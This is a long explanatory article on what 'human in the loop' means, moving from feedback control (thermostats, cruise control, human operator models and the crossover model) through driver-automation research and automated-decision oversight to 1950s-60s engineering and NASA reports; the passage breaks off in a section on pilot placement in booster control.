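# The meaning of "human in the loop", from control engineering to AI ethics and autonomous weapons policy

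## What a loop is and where a person can stand in it

A "human in the loop" is a person who has some part in running an automatic system. Control engineers, who study how to keep a machine or process at a set speed, temperature or position, used the phrase for a person who did one of the jobs in a feedback loop. (Older texts have "man in the loop".) People now also use it for a doctor who signs off a computer's diagnosis, a worker who labels pictures so that a program can learn from them, an officer who authorises a weapon to fire, and an official whose review keeps a decision from legally counting as fully automated. Some of these people are not part of anything an engineer would call a loop.

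### The thermostat and its return path

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, starts with a household furnace and its thermostat. Someone sets the dial to 65°F, the desired value, which engineers call the setpoint or reference. A sensor in the thermostat measures the air temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the setpoint. The controller, here simple switching logic, uses the difference to command the gas on if the room is too cold and off once it is slightly too warm. The furnace is the actuator, the part with enough power to change the temperature. It heats the house, the house loses some of that heat through its walls and roof, and the sensor measures the new room temperature. This last step, the return path, makes the arrangement a loop because each command alters the measurement on which the next command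 depends.

A loop of this kind controls what it measures, which may differ from what its owner cares about. If the thermostat hangs near a lit fireplace, a person in the study can be cold while the reading stays at the setpoint. The textbook also repeats a story about a human in a control loop, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300°. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap to keep the reading down.

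Without the return path, engineers speak of an open loop. A toaster heats for a set time and nothing in it measures the bread. The textbook puts numbers on the difference with a car's cruise control. Suppose that each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope takes off 5 mph, so that

speed = 10 × throttle − 5 × slope.

An open-loop controller divides the desired speed by 10 and holds the throttle there. On the flat, a driver who wants 65 mph gets 65. On a 1% hill the car drops to 60 and stays there, since the speedometer has no connection to the throttle. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle from the error:

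throttle = 10 × (desired speed − actual speed).

Put that into the equation for speed, collect the terms, and the result is

speed = (100 × desired speed − 5 × slope) / 101.

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph. But this controller needs some error to hold the throttle open at all, so on the flat the car settles slightly below its target, at about 64.4 mph. A designer can shrink both errors by making the controller react more strongly to a given error, but too strong a reaction can make the system unstable, as when a public-address system squeals.

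Whether a system is open or closed loop also depends on which quantity you consider. The steam-engineering company Spirax Sarco describes a heating system that adjusts the temperature of the radiator water according to the temperature outdoors. A sensor in the water provides the feedback for a closed loop that controls the water temperature. Because the room has no sensor, the system is open loop with respect to room temperature and does not respond when the people inside are too warm or too cold.

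A person can do any of the jobs in a closed loop. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Types of Control Actions*, a chapter from a control course, classifies driving a car and adjusting a shower as "human-in-the-loop" control. In the shower, the bather's skin senses the temperature, the bather compares it with the temperature they want, and their hand adjusts the tap. The course's other example is the Segway, a two-wheeled upright scooter that has two loops running at once. An automatic loop keeps the scooter from falling over, and the rider closes the other by choosing direction and speed. The thermostat also has a second loop, in which a person who feels chilly turns the dial.

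### Being informed and being able to act

An office worker who asks colleagues to keep her in the loop mostly wants to be kept informed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this everyday sense from the engineering one by what is passed along and where it goes. In the everyday sense, information circulates among a group of people, and nobody normally expects the recipient to act on it. In a control loop, readings come in from the sensors and instructions go back out to the actuators.

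In ordinary speech, a person "in the loop" may have a say in a decision or may only be kept informed. Merriam-Webster's entry for *the loop* covers both people who know about something and people who have influence or control over it. The entry for *in the loop* in the *American Heritage Idioms Dictionary* (2002) includes a share in making the decision, and dates the idiom to the 1970s. The idiom's origin is unsettled. Political Dictionary's *Out of the Loop* reports rival derivations from aircraft control systems and from the military.

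Suppose a tenant's phone displays the temperature of her flat, but only the landlord can change the setting. The tenant is in the loop in the sense of being informed, but she is not part of the control loop, so if her phone breaks, the flat heats exactly as before. An organisation that describes its staff as "in the loop" could mean that they are informed or that they are part of the control loop, and the difference matters greatly to anyone who relies on them to catch a mistake.

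### In, on and out

Policy writers usually have a third thing in mind. The loop, for them, is a decision-making process, as DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer, puts it, and the preposition tells how close a person stands to the decision. In the commonest present usage:

- With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person commands or approves the action.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
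- With the human *out of* the loop (some writers say *off*), the system acts with no human input.

These wordings are a little stricter than general usage. According to DiNapoli, "in" generally conveys only some degree of direct involvement, and "on" some kind of oversight. These wordings are close to the definitions Human Rights Watch gave for weapons in 2012.

Among researchers who study pilots and drivers, "out of the loop" often describes a person who is present, and perhaps responsible, but has lost track of what the automation is doing. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, tried to settle the definitions for cars. Their group included members from universities, carmakers and public agencies in Europe, North America and Japan, who initially disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. They eventually based their definitions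 on physical control and monitoring, which meant both watching the driving situation and understanding how it is likely to develop. A driver in the loop has physical control of the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop has given up physical control but still monitors. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even if they have physical control.

A driver daydreaming in a car with no automation is therefore "out of the loop" by this definition, though the policy sense of the phrase does not apply to her car. The policy terms classify systems by the role the design gives a person, whereas Merat and colleagues classify drivers by what they are doing at a given moment. They treat these states as points on a continuum because a driver's engagement can decline gradually.

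### Four questions to ask of any loop

Because the label covers so much, a reader who meets it needs to find out:

1. Which loop is it?
2. What does the person do in it?
3. How much time and information does the person have?
4. Does the person's action change the result?

Wilson and colleagues say a careful study of people working with machines should establish nearly the same things: who takes part and in what position, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect.

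Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argues that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless until one names the task. It gives the example of a toaster and a landmine, which both leave people out of the loop once someone has set them going. The same is true of "in the loop". In debates about drones, according to *Understanding “the Loop”* (Marra and McNeil, 2013), the loop is the "OODA loop" of the US Air Force pilot and strategist John Boyd, who broke a fighter pilot's decision into four steps: observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide, and act. If software does all the observing and most of the orienting before an operator decides to strike, she is in the loop at the decision step but mostly absent from the first two, so a writer who calls her "in the loop" needs to specify which steps she performs.

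A human in a control loop may set the desired value, read the instrument, work out the correction or turn the valve. A person working with a computer program that recommends decisions may approve each one, veto some, repair any damage afterwards or supply the examples the program learns from. The machine's default when the person does nothing also matters a good deal. An operator who has dozed off holds everything up if the machine waits for an instruction to proceed, but lets everything through if it goes ahead unless somebody halts it.

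A role that looks sound on paper can be impossible to perform if the person lacks time or information. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes, and that a person can rescue an automated system from an unforeseen situation only with enough time to react and an interface that helps. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this into things an auditor could look for, such as whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift, whether they have other tasks to do at the same time, whether anyone has measured how fast they react, and whether the screen gives them the reasoning behind each decision in plain language and a score for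 the system's confidence. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says it cannot establish compliance with the law.

A person's role also depends on their influence over the result. Under European guidelines cited in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a clerk who routinely applies a computer's verdicts without any real influence on them does not count as human involvement. A person may lack influence because nobody gave them the authority to overrule the system. Even when they have formal authority, the EDPS notes, operators may hold back from overriding a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves right.

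How often people overrule the machine does not show whether they are checking its recommendations. A reviewer who has approved a thousand in a row may have read every one and found nothing wrong, or may have stopped reading after ten. One way to tell these reviewers apart is to insert deliberate errors and see who notices. The EDPS checklist includes such drills, provided they harm nobody, with a record of how quickly and accurately the operators respond.

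### The driver with adaptive cruise control

DiNapoli gives an everyday case in which the label depends on which loop is meant. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed, and when it detects traffic ahead, it eases the throttle or brakes without further input from the driver. A driver on a motorway might switch it on and keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road.

Whether a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop or on it depends on which task the loop refers to. She is in the loop of driving the car, because she steers, chose to engage the system and can disengage it whenever she likes. But she is on the loop that keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, because the car does the sensing, comparing and braking while she watches.

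Both descriptions can be right because driving contains several loops, one inside another. Merat and colleagues, following earlier work on driver behaviour, distinguish three. In the innermost loop, drivers steer, brake and accelerate, over milliseconds to seconds. In the middle loop, they change lanes and get through junctions, over seconds to minutes. In the outermost, they choose a route, over minutes to hours. Adaptive cruise control takes over part of the innermost loop and leaves the rest to the driver. She therefore fits none of the researchers' categories perfectly, because she still physically controls the steering but not the speed.

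In the distance-keeping loop, the driver watches the road. Slides from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, VTTI (2017), describe a driver in this position as passively monitoring whether the road streams past her eyes as she predicts it should. On that account she still makes a comparison, much as the thermostat does, but she issues no command while what she sees matches her prediction. If they stop matching, she has to re-enter a loop that runs in milliseconds to seconds. She can see the road, but she may not be able to tell whether the car has detected the lorry ahead unless the dashboard shows it. Pressing the brake changes the result if she does it in time. If she has been reading her phone for the past minute, the pedal still works and the system keeps the same label, but she is out of the loop in the drivers' sense.

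### What each kind of source can show

Four kinds of evidence tell us different things about a driver like this one. The owner's manual, like a statute or a military directive, shows what its writers meant by supervision. A block diagram or mathematical model shows what role the designers gave the driver. A driving simulator experiment can show whether, and how well, people perform that role under the test conditions. A crash investigation can show what a particular driver did on a particular road, but investigators usually start from a failure and may learn little about uneventful journeys.

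Merat and colleagues distinguish how drivers should use a system, which manufacturers specify, from how drivers actually use it, which human-factors researchers study. It is easy to confuse the two, most often by assuming that drivers do what the manual says. In more highly automated cars, designers may deliberately take the driver out of the loop. Merat and colleagues add that she may still need to stay on the loop in practice, because a system does not always behave as specified.

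## Mathematical models: the person as a component of a servomechanism

During the Second World War, antiaircraft gun crews tracked aircraft by hand and eye. A shell took seconds to reach an aircraft, and somebody had to follow the aircraft's direction continuously before anyone could work out where to aim. *A Study of Antiaircraft Tracking* (Atanasoff, Gaskill and colleagues, 1945) describes three people "whose role is essentially that of a servo-mechanism", a machine that uses feedback to drive a position or speed to a commanded value. One looked through a telescope and turned a control to keep the crosshair on the aircraft in elevation (up and down), another did the same in azimuth (left and right), and the third adjusted a range finder to get the distance. Each saw an error, such as the gap between crosshair and aircraft, and moved a control to reduce it.

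The Iowa State College team judged a man much less efficient than a mechanical or electrical servo at pointer matching, where a person turns a handle to line up one needle with another. They kept him at the telescope because the sensitivity and reliability of the human eye were hard to match mechanically, and because memory and reason let him do some things a servo could not. They thought machines were unlikely to replace him soon. But according to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering up to 1945, radar was already taking over, first for finding the range and later for tracking.

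### How the gunner became a research subject

Mindell's history explains why researchers studied gunners as though they were parts. In 1940 the US government's new National Defense Research Committee set up a section for fire control, which meant locating a target, predicting its path and aiming at it. Over the war the section and its successor awarded eighty contracts, worth slightly more than $10 million, including twenty-nine to academic institutions. More than sixty of the projects dealt with part of the land-based antiaircraft system, and some of these studied the human operator. Harold Hazen, who headed the successor division, warned against considering the pieces separately without keeping in mind their relation to the whole. On that view, engineers had to understand the man at the telescope as well as the motors to know how the system would behave.

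George Philbrick, an engineer in the same division, wrote in 1945 that people "track" during every conscious moment. In such tasks, he said, the "alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation". That is, the gap between where a thing is and where it should be is the information a person uses to close it. Mindell took his title from Philbrick's phrase.

The Iowa team built what they called a "job miniature". An electrical device that imitated an aircraft's motion moved a spot of light along a scale, and the subject turned a control to bring the spot back to the centre line. The imaginary aircraft flew at 240 miles an hour, and its closest distance ranged from about 930 to 4,700 yards depending on the test. Atanasoff and colleagues kept only the best quarter of the people they tried, paid them, and posted their scores. For each arrangement of the equipment, a group of about ten subjects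 did twenty runs, and the team discarded the first ten because the subjects were still improving.

Many of the results concerned the machine. Small finger-knobs worked with both hands gave about 65% as much error as the handwheels then in use. The team also studied "aided" tracking, in which turning the control moves the sight directly and also sets it drifting at a steady speed, so that the operator does not have to keep winding. They expressed the balance between the two effects as a ratio in seconds, direct movement divided by drift speed, and tested three values on two courses. On the faster course the typical error was 0.26 mil at a ratio of 0.057 seconds, 0.19 mil at 0.17 seconds and 0.22 mil at 0.29 seconds. (A mil is roughly a thousandth of a radian, or about a yard at a thousand yards.) The best ratio stayed near 0.17 seconds whether the aircraft was fast or slow, and other experiments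 suggested the same value for the handwheel. The team was inclined to attribute this to the typical man, which would mean that a human characteristic determined the best setting for the machine.

They also tried to write an equation for the tracker. Their guess was that his error at any moment is proportional to how fast he has to turn the control:

error = K × speed of the control.

This description fitted the larger effects, but they noted that a better one would probably need a time delay, because people take time to respond, and a random element, because people do not respond in exactly the same way twice. Later models contain both.

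The team did not know how far these results carried over to a real gun, because they had not been able to compare scores on the miniature with performance in the field. They called this a central problem. Their subjects, working alone and in silence, reached a typical error of 0.14 mil, while tests at Fort Monroe on slower courses had given an average error of 0.50 mil. Better knobs and better aiding may explain much of the difference, but so might the quiet room and the hand-picked subjects.

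### Smooth correction or separate corrections

Before the war, there was little hope of describing a person's behavior with a usable equation. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review written for NATO's aerospace research group, quotes a 1930 report to Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee that described a mathematical treatment of piloted flight as almost impossible. A pilot who works the controls one way in one aircraft will change his methods in another, perhaps without noticing, so an engineer who measures him in the first aircraft learns nothing certain about how he will fly the second.

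Arnold Tustin, a British electrical engineer, studied the "layer" who aimed a power-driven gun, using a simulated tank turret that the layer steered with a spring-loaded grip. He hoped to find that the layer's movements were approximately a linear function of the aiming error, because the well-developed theory of automatic servomechanisms would then apply to the layer too. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. No real person is linear, so Tustin, who published the work in 1947, split the layer's output into two parts. The first was the part that a linear formula, which engineers call a describing function, could reproduce. A describing function approximates how a nonlinear element, here a person, turns an input into an output. The second part was the rest of the output, which Tustin called the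 remnant.

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who had also worked on gun-laying, interpreted tracking records differently. In two papers titled *Theory of the Human Operator in Control Systems*, published posthumously in 1947 and 1948, he too treated the person as a chain of engineering parts: senses that detect a misalignment, a computing system that works out a response, muscles that amplify it, and limbs that act as linkages. But he argued that this chain works in separate steps. The operator sees an error, takes about 0.3 seconds to react, and then makes a quick movement whose course is set before it begins. Corrections come roughly half a second apart. The overall movement looks smooth because the operator anticipates the target's motion and the machinery smooths the transitions between corrections.

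This disagreement affects how a designer accounts for the gunner's delay. If the gunner corrects continuously, one fixed delay describes him reasonably well. If he corrects in steps, he can't respond to a swerve that comes just after he has begun a movement until his next movement, so the delay depends on when the aircraft swerves. Both men could also be right in a sense, since a linear formula can fit the average of many small steps.

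Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, drew a design rule from this kind of research in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954). They argued that the designer should arrange the machine so that the operator need act only as a simple amplifier, moving the control in proportion to the error on the display. A ship or submarine responds slowly to its controls, so a helmsman who turns the wheel only in proportion to the error will overshoot. To avoid this, he has to judge how fast the error is shrinking and ease off early. Birmingham and Taylor wanted the equipment to do this calculus for him. An aided control does some of the work, and so does a "quickened" display, which combines the error with its rate of change into one signal that the operator only has to keep at zero.

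Quickened displays are attractive because people do proportional tasks consistently but find anticipation difficult. However, the marker on a quickened display combines the vessel's position with its motion, so the operator no longer sees exactly where the vessel is. She can hold the marker very steady without knowing much about the situation.

### A formula for the operator, term by term

The experiments that McRuer and Krendel rely on most look much like the Iowa one. A screen displays only the error between a constantly changing command and the machine's actual output, and the subject works a stick to keep that error at zero. Engineers call this a compensatory display. The subject is then in the position of the controller in the cruise-control example, with an error coming in and a command going out. A common version of the formula for what a trained person does with that error is

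Yp = Kp × e^(−jωτ) × (TL·jω + 1) / [(TI·jω + 1) × (TN·jω + 1)]

Here Yp is the person's describing function and ω is how fast the error swings to and fro, in radians per second. (A full swing is 2π radians, so 3 radians per second is about one swing every two seconds.) The j is the square root of −1, which lets one expression keep track of both the size of a response and its timing. The terms stand for different things the person does:

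- Kp is the gain, or how far she moves the stick for a given error. It has no typical value of its own because she adjusts it to the machine. If an engineer makes the controls twice as sensitive, a practised operator soon moves them about half as far.
- e^(−jωτ) is the reaction delay. It leaves the size of the response alone and shifts it later by τ seconds. If one lumps the muscles in with it, as the simpler model below does, measured values include 0.18 seconds for an easy machine and 0.33 seconds for a difficult one.
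- TL is the lead, which is anticipation. A person using lead responds to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. For a machine with a sluggishness of a third of a second, one pilot supplied a lead of about a third of a second to cancel it.
- TI is the lag, or smoothing. A person using lag responds to the error accumulated over some time, and lets quick flickers pass.
- TN is the muscle lag, the time that the muscles and arm need to build up a movement. McRuer and Krendel's figures for a stiff rudder pedal work out at about 0.1 seconds. A stick that moves freely, without a spring, adds roughly another 0.1 seconds to the total delay.

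A fuller version has one more term for very slow swings, which seldom affects stability.

The remnant is everything the subject does that this formula does not reproduce. To isolate it, experimenters often build the command signal from several sine waves (ten in one widely used version), chosen so that their sum looks random and the subject cannot learn it. Any movement at another frequency must have come from the subject. The remnant grows with the error and is larger when the task requires anticipation. Some of it remains even without a command signal, which keeps the whole loop moving slightly.

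The known sine waves also guard against an easy mistake, which is to measure the machine instead of the operator. Because the system is a loop, the operator's random movements come back to her as part of the error. If an experimenter simply compares her output with the error at frequencies where her own noise dominates, the result will be close to −1/Yc, where Yc is the formula for the machine's response.

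The remnant also provides some evidence on the dispute between Tustin and Craik. If a person sampled the error at perfectly regular intervals, the record would have sharp peaks at predictable frequencies. McRuer and Krendel report that the remnant is instead continuous and fairly smooth, which is evidence against a fixed internal clock but does not rule out steps at irregular intervals. They suggest that the remnant comes mainly from random variation in the person's delay or gain, which they say could equally be described as a varying sampling rate. They also found that the operator's movements become visibly pulse-like when controlling a machine requires a great deal of anticipation. Craik's description therefore seems best for hard tasks, while the smooth formula is adequate for many others.

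### The person changes to suit the machine

Pilots adapt in a fairly regular way, although in 1930 their adaptability had seemed to rule out a general theory. McRuer and Krendel illustrate this with a professional instructor pilot who gripped a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger while a computer behind the screen simulated one machine after another. They then slid the paper traces of his movements and the error over each other to see what matched. In the formulas for the machines below, Kc is the machine's sensitivity, dividing by s means adding up over time, and multiplying by s means taking the rate of change.

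| What the machine does when the stick is held over | Machine (Yc) | What the operator's movements resembled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts to a new position and stays there | Kc | the error accumulated over time | 0.18 s |
| Moves at a steady speed | Kc/s | the error itself | 0.14 s |
| Moves faster and faster | Kc/s² | the rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |
| Runs away, and keeps going with the stick centred | Kc/(s − 2) | the error itself | 0.07 s |

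(The top row comes from a different subject, a relatively untrained non-pilot, so its delay is not comparable with the rest.)

Steering a car at moderate speed is roughly the Kc/s case, because holding the wheel over changes the heading at a steady rate. A spacecraft with no damping is closer to Kc/s², because a push on the controls makes it turn faster and faster until someone pushes the other way.

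Now multiply each person by their machine. Someone who accumulates the error (Kp/s) and works a machine that moves in proportion (Kc) gives Kp·Kc/s. Someone who responds in proportion (Kp) and works a machine that accumulates (Kc/s) gives Kp·Kc/s again. The pilot who responds to the rate of change (Kp·s), faced with a machine that accumulates twice (Kc/s²), also gives Kp·Kc/s. The runaway machine gives nearly the same thing except for slow swings. In each case the person has supplied whatever the machine lacked, so that the two together come out alike. McRuer and Krendel call the result the crossover model:

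Yp·Yc ≈ ωc·e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

The crossover model has only two parameters, τ and ωc. τ is an effective delay that combines reaction time and muscle lag, less any quick anticipation the person uses to offset them. ωc is the crossover frequency. The machine follows the command closely during swings slower than ωc, because the loop's response is then larger than the error. Above ωc the response is too weak for the machine to follow closely, so a higher ωc means tighter control.

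The same measurements support Birmingham and Taylor's advice. The instructor pilot's delay was 0.14 seconds when he could act as a plain amplifier and 0.43 seconds when he had to respond to the rate of change, so anticipation cost him almost 0.3 seconds. In more rigorous measurements that McRuer and Krendel reproduce, the corresponding delays were 0.18 and 0.33 seconds. Pilots also give worse marks to aircraft that need a lot of it. (They use the Cooper-Harper scale, which grades an aircraft by how much the pilot must compensate for its faults.)

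One experiment measured this effort differently, by having a pilot control the pitch of a simulated aircraft while also balancing an unstable second task in roll. The equipment made the roll task harder when he kept the pitch error small and easier when the error grew. The difficulty level at which the roll task settled indicated how much capacity the main task left him. The scores agreed closely with pilots' own ratings. A pilot can therefore hold two aircraft equally steady but have much less capacity to spare in one of them if something else goes wrong.

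### A worked case: how 0.2 seconds can undo control

Suppose an operator and machine have a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and an effective delay of 0.3 seconds, and we want to know whether a swing in the error dies out or keeps going.

The 1/(jω) in the model makes every response lag the error by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The delay adds ωc × τ = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians, which is about 52°. So at the crossover frequency the correction comes 142° late. If it came 180° late, half a full cycle, it would push the machine the same way the error was already going. At the crossover frequency it would also be exactly as large as the error that prompted it, so the swing would feed itself indefinitely. The distance left before that point is the phase margin:

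phase margin = 180° − 90° − 52° = 38°.

With 38° in hand, a disturbance produces a wobble or two and then settles.

If the delay grows to 0.5 seconds and nothing else changes, its share of the phase lag becomes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 radians, or about 86°, and the phase margin falls to about 4°. The operator's corrections now arrive so late that each one nearly renews the swing it should remove, even though she is still looking at the right display, pushing the right way, and reacting extremely quickly by the standards of most human decisions. At a delay of about 0.52 seconds the margin reaches zero, and beyond that the swings grow.

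The calculation is the same whether the extra 0.2 seconds comes from fatigue, a free-moving stick, or slowness in the machine itself, because the effective delay includes lags from both the person and the machine.

An operator who notices the wobble will usually respond more gently, which lowers ωc. At 2 radians per second with the same half-second delay, the phase margin recovers to about 33°. The price is looser control. For slowly varying commands, McRuer and Krendel derive a handy approximation in which the typical error, as a fraction of the typical size of the command, is

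ωi / (√3 × ωc),

where ωi is the fastest rate at which the command varies. With ωi at 1 radian per second, backing off from 3 to 2 raises the error from roughly 20% to roughly 30% of the command. People make this trade without being told to. When the command varies too quickly to follow, trained subjects lower their gain and accept that they will miss some of it, because chasing every movement would make the error worse.

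Real measurements fall in the same range as the example. For the machine that moves at a steady speed, the data that McRuer and Krendel reproduce give a crossover of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, so the phase margin is about 41°. The machine that keeps accelerating is harder to control. Its operator responds more slowly, with a crossover of 3.25 radians per second and a delay of 0.33 seconds, and the phase margin falls to about 29°, which puts the loop closer to instability.

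The operator can also shorten the delay somewhat. As the command varies faster, people tense their muscles and respond sooner, by about 0.08 seconds for each additional radian per second. People may therefore respond more slowly in a test with a slowly varying signal than they would in a task with a faster one.

### How far the model reaches

McRuer and Krendel list nineteen sets of experiments behind these formulas, ranging from Tustin's turret to aircraft in flight. Different laboratories got remarkably consistent results, and the command signal or the type of stick explained most of the differences. That is a strong record for a mathematical description of human behaviour, though it covers only a rather special sort of behaviour.

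The numbers come from well-trained, highly motivated men giving one task their full attention in comfortable conditions. McRuer and Krendel say these numbers represent about the best control one can expect. They report that training raises the gain and shortens the delay, so a novice will have worse values. An ordinary pilot also may not be trying to hold the error at zero. For much of a flight, he waits until the aircraft has strayed by an amount he cares about, makes an adjustment, and waits again. If his control is modeled as continuous, its gain appears very low.

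The formula also holds only while conditions stay steady. A different command signal or machine requires new values, and the formula does not describe an abrupt change partway through a run. The subject's behavior also changes if the screen shows the command separately from the machine's output, or if the command repeats often enough for her to learn it, because she can then act on what is about to happen instead of waiting for an error. A gunner who can see an aircraft beginning to bank, for example, has information that a moving dot does not give him. Most real piloting also involves several loops at once, for which McRuer and Krendel had much less data.

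Even within its proper range, the model is accurate only near the crossover frequency. Pilots differ consistently from one another at low frequencies, where each can use a personal style without endangering stability. Those differences almost disappear as the machine becomes harder to control.

Researchers based a test on this last fact. They gave the subject an unstable machine and slowly increased its rate of divergence until the subject lost control. At that point the subject has no freedom to choose how to control the machine, and the rate of divergence is approximately 1/τ, where τ is the subject's effective delay. A person who keeps control up to about 5.5 radians per second therefore has an effective delay of about 0.18 seconds. Laboratories used the method to look for the effects of alcohol, drugs, fatigue, heat and noise, which they hoped to measure with a single number.

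The formula relates a person's control movements to an error she is trying to remove, so it does not describe someone supervising an automatic system. If she makes no movements because the machine is doing the correcting, the formula cannot be fitted.

### What being in this loop involves

McRuer and Krendel use the phrase "pilot-in-the-loop systems analysis" for a relationship that an engineer can check. The machine's output reaches the person as an error, the person's movement reaches the machine, and the stability of the whole system depends on both. Most of the machines in these experiments are unstable without control. Paperwork can wait for an absent official to approve it, but an unstable aircraft departs from its course as soon as the pilot stops responding. A response that is half a second late may be worse than none.

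They objected to treating the pilot as an afterthought and called him an active, knowledgeable part of the system, but by "knowledgeable" they meant that he knew how to fly the aircraft. Their equations have a term for how quickly he reacts, but none for whether he agrees with the destination or would be held responsible for taking the aircraft there.

The subjects in the Iowa experiment were fully in the loop in the engineer's sense, but they did not know that their task imitated antiaircraft gunnery, because Atanasoff and colleagues had not told them. They sat in a quiet room and competed for good scores by turning a pair of knobs to keep a spot of light on a line. They corrected so continually that the spot swung across the line and back about every two seconds, with errors of a fraction of a mil.

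## Engineering reports: the phrase in print and the move to supervision

Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the earliest known printed use of "human in the loop" to notes on target tracking by Henry Birmingham and colleagues, in a 1958 *Report of Naval Progress* from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers had begun writing equations for people in control loops more than ten years earlier. In 1954, Birmingham and Taylor had advised designers to let the operator act as a simple amplifier.

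Anderson and Fort searched by hand, mainly in the Internet Archive, for "in the loop" and similar strings. Their search covered only scanned material, so it cannot rule out earlier uses. They think engineers were probably saying the phrase, or something like it, by the mid-1940s, and some similar wording appears in print. A 1948 textbook on servomechanisms has "components in the loop". Walston and Warren (1953) called a report *Analysis of the Human Operator in a Closed-Loop System*, and Bennett (1957) told a computer conference about the "tie-in of the human operator to the control loop" of an aircraft's navigation computer. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2023), in *The Human in the Loop in Automated Production Processes*, also trace the phrase to control engineering, though the oldest work they cite for it is from 1960.

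By 1963 this vocabulary was common enough for Joseph Shea, a manager of NASA's Apollo programme, to list "man out of the loop" among the catch phrases of the day. He thought the matter often came down to semantics.

Recent writers mostly prefer "human" to "man", but the change is harder to date because the early documents use both. Pedelty's *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications* (1965) uses "human in the loop" on one page and "man-machine systems" a few pages later. Smith's volume *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (1967) has the subtitle *Man in the Loop* but often calls the person in the loop "the human operator". Neither Anderson and Fort nor Fröhlich and colleagues counted how often each wording appeared from year to year, so their histories do not date the change.

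The reports by Pedelty and Smith give nearly opposite reasons for having a person in the loop. NASA paid for both within about two years.

### Pedelty: copy the human, then remove the human

Pedelty, at the American University in Washington, asked whether artificial intelligence was ready for immediate use in the space sciences and answered with an unequivocal "no". The review begins by dividing control systems into those that run without a human in the loop and receive fairly constant commands, as a thermostat does, and those that include a human.

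Engineers had drawn this line according to what they understood. At first they automated only those systems that they understood thoroughly and whose performance they could judge by a simple criterion. Everywhere else, they still needed a person to supply judgment, decisions and adaptation. Pedelty described the history of automatic control as machinery gradually taking over these human functions, usually by repeating three steps:

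1. Get a system working with a human in the loop.
2. Work out what the human does to control it.
3. Design machinery that does the same thing.

If the copy is precise and reliable enough, the designers can remove the human. Otherwise the human stays, but has less tedious work and more attention to spare. Pedelty's example is the autopilot, which keeps an aircraft steady in roll, pitch and heading, freeing the pilot to navigate and plan. The pilot still has to watch for other aircraft, bad weather and obstructions. Pedelty thought it typical for the machine to take the routine tasks and the person to keep the rest, until better sensors and actuators let the machine take over some of those too.

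Working out what the human does is the difficult step. Controllers in 1965 needed a detailed specification of every variable and how the variables affected one another, and pilots cannot simply describe what they do in that much detail. The describing function provides this specification for a person tracking an error on a screen, but only for one machine at a time, because people adapt to whatever they are controlling.

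Pedelty hoped that learning machines would eventually do much of this work. The ideal machine would take in everything the operator senses, predict what the operator will do next, and receive a reward for each correct prediction. Pedelty called it "too naive" to expect a loosely organised black box to learn this from scratch, and proposed dividing the control task into parts beforehand.

On this account, a human is in the loop because nobody has yet built a good enough substitute, and the human's approval has no special standing. Pedelty used the term "man-machine systems" for data-analysis systems in which a person makes the final decision, which many people today would call "human in the loop".

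### Smith: whoever is aboard takes command

Richard Smith worked for the aerospace company General Dynamics, which produced a sixteen-volume series on flight control for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. *Man in the Loop*, the tenth volume, concerns boosters, the rockets that lift a spacecraft off the ground. Boosters had a different history from aircraft. Early aeroplanes were unstable without a pilot, and as autopilots took over the stabilising, the pilot's main role changed from "a stabilizing element to that of a systems manager". Missiles had flown without a crew from the start, and by 1967 engineers were removing some of their automation so that astronauts could take part.

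Smith therefore had to explain why anyone would put a person into a loop that already worked. He granted that a human operator can "sometimes" provide control that no hardware or software can, but he thought the human characteristics behind this could not be evaluated numerically. Often the man was aboard for some other purpose. Smith argued that when a man is present, he has, "by convention", command authority over the system. To exercise it, he needs enough information to judge the situation and some means of interrupting or altering any automatic function. If he interrupts a loop, he has to be able to run it, so he must have been monitoring it actively beforehand. Since he has to be ready to perform as an essential part of the loop, the designers "may as well" make him one. Smith observed that the pilot may in this way acquire jobs that an automatic system could have done efficiently.

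Smith argued that convention puts the pilot in charge, so engineers have to give him whatever he needs to be in charge in practice. The pilot's control tasks therefore follow from his authority. Smith did not claim that the pilot's judgment is better than the machine's.

Smith did think that people bring something unusual to a control loop. An ordinary controller reacts to the current error, whereas a person compares the state they want with the state that will result if nothing changes, then plans a series of actions to close the gap. Smith concluded that a person can replace some elements of a control system but that the reverse is not generally true. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Pedelty's three steps.

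### Where to put the pilot

Smith considered two places for a pilot in a booster's control system. In the more obvious design, the pilot interrupts the forward path of the loop and has complete manual control. Smith judged a pilot's ability to keep a booster stable about all three axes "marginal at best". The pilot would have to adjust his gain and anticipation at various stages of the flight, and do so differently for roll than for pitch and yaw. Smith thought manual control might do as an emergency procedure.

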